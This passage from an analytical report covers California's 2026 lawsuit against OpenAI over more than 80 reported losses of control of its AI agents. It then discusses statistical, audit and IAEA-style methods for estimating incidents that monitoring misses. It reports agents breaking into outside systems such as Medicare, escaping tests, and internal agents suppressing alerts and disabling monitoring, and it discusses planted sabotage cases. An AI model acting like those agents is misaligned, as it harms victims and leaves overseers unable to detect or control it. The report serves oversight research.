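California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI for information around the start of October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, which NPR notes is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number doesn't measure how serious the cases were, and it could include some that did no harm.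 It also isn't comparable with the 100 organisations that OpenAI warned, because one escape can affect several victims.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI sent some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, rather than details of every incident it knew about. The messages described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, a state with subpoena power had received little more about individual incidents than OpenAI had already told the public or the victims.

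OpenAI's reply is more general than the accusation. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The company also says it engaged constructively with the state, but none of this settles whether it withheld the full list. If it did, it may have a defensible reason, since other victims' security could depend on the details, but it hasn't given one in these statements.

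Even a full list of known incidents might leave some out. Bonta pointed out that, in early October, OpenAI had reported discovering that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Why the suit isn't about SB 53

The state accuses OpenAI of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, which means harming a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53. The state wants the court to order changes at the company, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation.

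Those fines could be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations very differently if, for example, it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a single violation, so the state had good reason to use that law if it thought the facts clearly fitted.

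California's emergency services office decided only that the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident under SB 53, so its decision does not show that OpenAI met its other duties under the law. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies. A similar allegation could support a case under SB 53 if those policies are part of the framework the company must publish and follow. A court might also consider a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices.

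The suit shows that California didn't need a frontier AI law to take a developer to court. It also suggests that the reporting law hadn't given the attorney general the information he wanted. His office had to ask OpenAI how often the company had lost control of its agents, months after the most serious case became public.

### Which channels worked

Victims and developers discovered the cases in the table. Hugging Face spotted the July attack, and OpenAI then searched its own records and found the Medicare break-in and many others. The two discoveries are less independent than they look. OpenAI had its own alert on 19 July, so it might well have found its link to Hugging Face anyway, but little evidence suggests that it would have searched billions of old runs without a scandal.

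Governments and outside evaluators mostly added detail afterwards. METR's investigators established what the agents had been trying to do, the Australian parliament obtained the dates, and California obtained the figure of 80. All of them started with an incident that somebody else had found, and they knew whom to ask.

There is no public sign that system cards, satellite images or government tests uncovered any of these break-ins, and some of these methods were never likely to. Tests, for example, measure what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long hacking operations, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the attack, but the institute couldn't see that OpenAI's agents were carrying one out. Embedded evaluators arrived only in October, so the summer's incidents are no evidence of how well they work. Officials may have learned from confidential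 reports about cases that remain secret, though the European Commission still learned of some break-ins from the press.

In each case that came to light, the victim had good security, or the developer had kept the records and was willing to search them. Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock, yet it missed an intruder for almost three months. A small business would be much less likely to notice one and would depend on the developer to tell it.

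## How could anyone measure what monitoring misses?

Any list of AI incidents leaves out those that nobody has found or reported, and nobody can tell from the list alone how many are missing. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since 1991, when they discovered that Iraq had hidden most of a weapons programme from them.

### Accurate but incomplete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they count and measure on site. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that for about 20 years the agency concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, but argues that it always had the legal right to look further.

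For years, inspectors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, visited the same few buildings, an inspector recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. Iraqi officials escorted them, and they couldn't tell what was happening behind the earth banks, 30 to 40 metres high, that Iraq had built to protect against air attack. After the Gulf War, an IAEA team found a large area behind the banks where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), Iraq had declared one site as containing nuclear material, and the IAEA eventually found 30 sites with nuclear activities.

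Even if Iraq had correctly declared every gram of uranium in the buildings that inspectors visited, the inspectors would still have missed its weapons programme. Safeguards experts therefore ask whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Most checks on AI companies address only correctness. An evaluator who reruns every test in a system card can show that the scores are accurate, but won't learn about a model that has no card.

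In a 2003 article for the IAEA, Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reforms, described its answer to this "completeness problem". Under the Additional Protocol, which the agency approved in 1997 and countries can choose to accept, inspectors get information about everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste. They can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples outside declared sites. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole. Its analysts ask, for example, whether a country has imported more specialised equipment than its declared programme needs.

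The closest equivalent in AI is to check whether a developer's records account for all its computing power. Brundage and colleagues point out that a gap in those records could mean the company doesn't fully understand its own activities, or that it is misleading its auditors. But the records would have to be very accurate. If a developer had a million chips and its records explained what 90% of them did last quarter, the 100,000 left unexplained would be roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

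Even with wider powers, inspectors need a lot of cooperation. Hooper contrasts South Africa, which cooperated through a long and difficult review of its past nuclear activities, with North Korea, whose cooperation eroded as inspectors found problems. The IAEA could reach a conclusion only about South Africa. Inspecting AI is even harder because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy the file, whereas enriching uranium takes special equipment and can leave traces in the environment. Countries also accept nuclear inspections by treaty, but no outside inspector appears to have a routine legal right to search an American developer's systems for undisclosed models.

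### What two lists have in common

Suppose two organisations compile lists of AI incidents independently. If the second has found 30% of the incidents on the first list, it has probably found about 30% of all incidents. That reasoning gives an estimate of the total:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on the two lists, and m is the number that appear on both. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and public health researchers use it to estimate how many cases of a disease went unreported.

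Suppose a regulator receives 40 incident reports from developers and 30 from victims, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The regulator knows about 58 different incidents, so it is probably missing about 42. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of the formula for small samples, which in this example gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

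The method fails if one report prompts the other. Suppose there really were 100 incidents, but developers now warn the victims of the incidents they report, and this leads 16 more of those victims to send in reports. The victims' list grows to 46 and the overlap to 28, so the formula gives 40 × 46 ÷ 28, or about 66. The regulator still knows about the same 58 incidents and is still missing 42, but it seems to be missing only 8.

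In practice, one list can influence what appears on another. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, explains that a doctor may record a death as work-related because the police or labour inspectors already know about it. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If they all reported those incidents to a regulator, the victims' list would consist partly of OpenAI's discoveries, which would make the estimate of total incidents too low. But a victim who knows that the developer has already reported an incident may not report it too, which would make the estimate too high.

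Some incidents are also harder for everyone to notice. Both the developer and the victim are more likely to notice an agent that crashes a server than one that quietly copies a file. The two lists will then share most of the conspicuous incidents and omit many of the quiet ones, so the estimate will again be too low.

Researchers can reduce the first problem by choosing their sources carefully. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes how researchers merged two sets of official death records that depended heavily on each other, then compared the result with church records. A review of French health data, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, strongly recommends at least three sources, because researchers need an additional source to assess whether the others depend on each other.

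Public databases of AI incidents can't easily fill this role. The largest crowdsourced one, the AI Incident Database, contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that this database and the OECD's aggregate news reports, so they are likely to include many of the same incidents and to miss those that the news doesn't cover.

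The raw counts are also a poor guide to which companies are most dangerous. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible in its data. A company can therefore rank higher because it discloses more of its failures.

### A clean random sample

Random sampling can only limit how much misbehaviour there could be in the records an evaluator can sample. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly drawn records is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so an evaluator who finds none can take 3/n as an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can estimate that fewer than 15% of pages have one.

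Suppose a company's agents carried out a million runs last month. An evaluator reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and all are clean. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, so the million runs could include anywhere from zero to about 1,000 bad ones. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet had a particular complication.

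A limit of 0.1% is useful for common misbehaviour such as cheating on tests, but much less useful for misbehaviour that would be disastrous even once. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad run among a million, the evaluator would have to read 950,000 runs.

The upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that limits that look cautious can lead to poor decisions, and recommend using what is already known. If a company's agents escaped from tests dozens of times last year, one sample with no escapes is a weak reason to expect none this year.

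All of this depends on every run having the same chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the million runs were bad, and all of them came from one secret project. If the company chooses 3,000 runs from its other projects, the evaluator will find nothing wrong, and the result would be the same if the secret project had 50,000 bad runs. The evaluator therefore can't use the sample to put an upper limit on misbehaviour across the company.

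Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. This can happen even if the company is honest. For example, an employee who gathers records for an evaluator might start with the best-organised projects. The evaluator needs to draw the sample from a complete list of runs and check that list against something the same staff didn't compile, such as records of which chips were busy.

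### Planting cases to see who finds them

A random sample is also useless if the reviewers can't recognise misbehaviour. One way to test them is to plant known cases in the sample, without telling them which they are, and count how many they find.

Suppose testers plant 20 cases in which an agent tries to sabotage research, and the company's agent monitoring catches 14. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. With 200 planted cases and 140 catches, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

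The company can use this rate to adjust its other figures. If its agent monitoring flagged 35 genuine attempts at sabotage in the same month, the true number was probably about 50, and plausibly between 41 and 73. Random samples need the same adjustment. If the evaluator who read 3,000 transcripts and found nothing bad would have recognised only 70% of bad ones, the upper limit on bad runs rises from 1,000 to about 1,430.

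But the result applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers planted. Perhaps ten of the 20 cases were blatant, such as deleting a colleague's files, and ten were subtle, such as slightly altering the data for an experiment. If the monitoring caught all ten blatant cases and four of the subtle ones, 70% is an average of 100% and 40%. If real sabotage is mostly subtle, 40% is a much better guide to how much of it the monitoring would catch. The test didn't measure whether the monitoring catches agents stealing passwords, since nobody planted a case of that. Models that recognise tests may also behave less naturally in them, so staged sabotage may be easier or harder to catch than real sabotage.

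An evaluator's thoroughness is harder to test this way. A company's board could pick 20 past incidents and, without disclosing them to the evaluator, see how many it finds. These would be more realistic than invented cases. But staff had already discovered all of them, so they would probably be easier to find than incidents nobody at the company knows about.

### Who could do this today?

| Method | Data needed | Does anyone outside the companies have it? |
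|---|---|---|
| Comparing lists | At least two independent lists of incidents, with enough detail to match them | Partly. California's emergency services office and the European Commission receive reports from developers, and can compare them with reports from the public or the press |
| Random sampling | A complete list of runs, the right to choose from it, and full transcripts | Possibly METR at Anthropic, though the published terms don't settle it. METR's reported access at OpenAI covers samples from one training run |
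| Planting cases | Permission to stage misbehaviour in a realistic setting, and secrecy from the reviewers | Only by invitation, as when a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's agent monitoring |

Neither government body appears to have published an estimate of the incidents it is missing. An estimate from California would be of little use while the state defines reportable incidents so narrowly that most break-ins are left out. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but outsiders will probably not be able to match them with other lists.

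More thorough audits would help. At the second of the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would get samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and information on previous incidents. With all three, an auditor could at least try to take a random sample and check how chips are used.

For now, nobody knows the answers to some questions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends "principled abstention" when experts can't agree on an estimate or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The total number of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may well be such a case, because finding the known ones depended so much on which companies searched their records.

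### Lessons from pilots and accountants

Good statistics can't make up for reports that people have reasons to withhold. Aviation has had some success in getting people to report. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, DC, after a misunderstanding about its approach, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

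The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes details that would identify them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their own mistakes, and airlines can learn from one another's near misses.

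AI developers could copy the incentive more easily than the anonymity. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but an anonymous report about an unreleased model that outperforms everything on sale could come from only a few companies. Aviation also has better evidence to check its reports against. A missing airliner is hard to overlook, whereas Services Australia took almost three months to find out about its intruder. Aviation authorities can also calculate an accident rate because they know roughly how many flights take off, but outsiders don't know how many runs AI agents carry out inside a company.

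Even in aviation, voluntary reports alone can't show how common a problem is. If reports double, flying may have become more dangerous or pilots more willing to report. A regulator that treats every rise in AI incident reports as a sign of worsening safety will discourage companies from reporting.

Financial auditors have legal access to a company's books and have still missed enormous frauds. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Congress responded by restricting what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

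Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in bank accounts had probably never existed. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for years. An auditor's best protection against this kind of fraud is to ask the bank directly, since documents that come through the company may be forged. Someone auditing an AI developer could likewise ask a cloud provider how much computing power the developer rented, and compare the answer with the developer's records.

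Auditors can check a company's records against outside ones only when someone else has a record. A payment has both a sender and a recipient, but a training run on the company's own chips may leave no trace in anyone else's files. AI auditors also lack accountants' detailed standards for deciding which errors are significant. Even a good audit may miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their two lower levels to detect some honest mistakes, but to be less likely to detect intentional lies.

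### How much certainty is enough?

No finite number of tests can prove that a company is hiding nothing. Some countries have made the same objection to the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear material. Rockwood quotes Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, who conceded that no safeguards system could give "absolute assurance". But inspectors can look for the signs that a hidden programme would leave. In 2003 they found none in Iraq and correctly judged it very unlikely that the country had restarted its weapons programme.

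A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it would probably have found something that was there. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has an undisclosed model far better than any it has announced, and an evaluator looks for one and finds nothing. If the evaluator had a 70% chance of finding such a model if one existed, the outsider should lower the estimate to about 7%. With only a 10% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the 70% would be hard to establish in practice, but the calculation shows why a finding of "no problems" means little without a description of the search.

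In the 1990s Iran invited the IAEA to visit sites around the country, but the two sides agreed in advance on the timing, places and equipment. The Washington Institute complains that Iran then presented the lack of findings as proof that nothing was wrong. An AI company could do the same with a narrow review by a respected evaluator.

A usable standard would specify what evaluators must be able to find, how quickly and how reliably. The IAEA's inspections partly work this way. The agency traditionally scheduled them according to how long a country would need to make a given material usable in a weapon. For plutonium in spent reactor fuel, it aimed to detect a diversion within three months. Under IAEA plans that Hooper describes, that could become a year once the agency was satisfied that the country had no hidden facilities. AI regulators could similarly do fewer routine checks on a company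 that lets evaluators look everywhere.

For AI, the standard might be a 90% chance of learning within 30 days that employees have started using a model much more capable than any the company has disclosed. Quarterly checks would be too slow. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and a period that long could fall entirely between two checks. The hardest part would be agreeing on what "much more capable" means, because AI has no unit of danger as settled as the kilograms of plutonium the IAEA can measure.

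Evaluators can also say which question they have answered. For some countries, the IAEA concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For others, it draws a weaker conclusion that covers only declared material. In June 2026 the EU (2026) noted that 75 countries had the stronger conclusion, while the agency was still working towards it for 63 others that had accepted the Additional Protocol. Evaluators of an AI company could likewise report whether they only confirmed that what the company showed them was accurate, or also looked for what it hadn't shown them and found nothing.

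Either conclusion would need an expiry date. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had been unable for a year to verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Inspectors once knew where that material was, but their old measurements can't show where it is now. An AI evaluator who loses access to a company has the same problem, which could become serious much sooner because a developer can train a new model in a few months.
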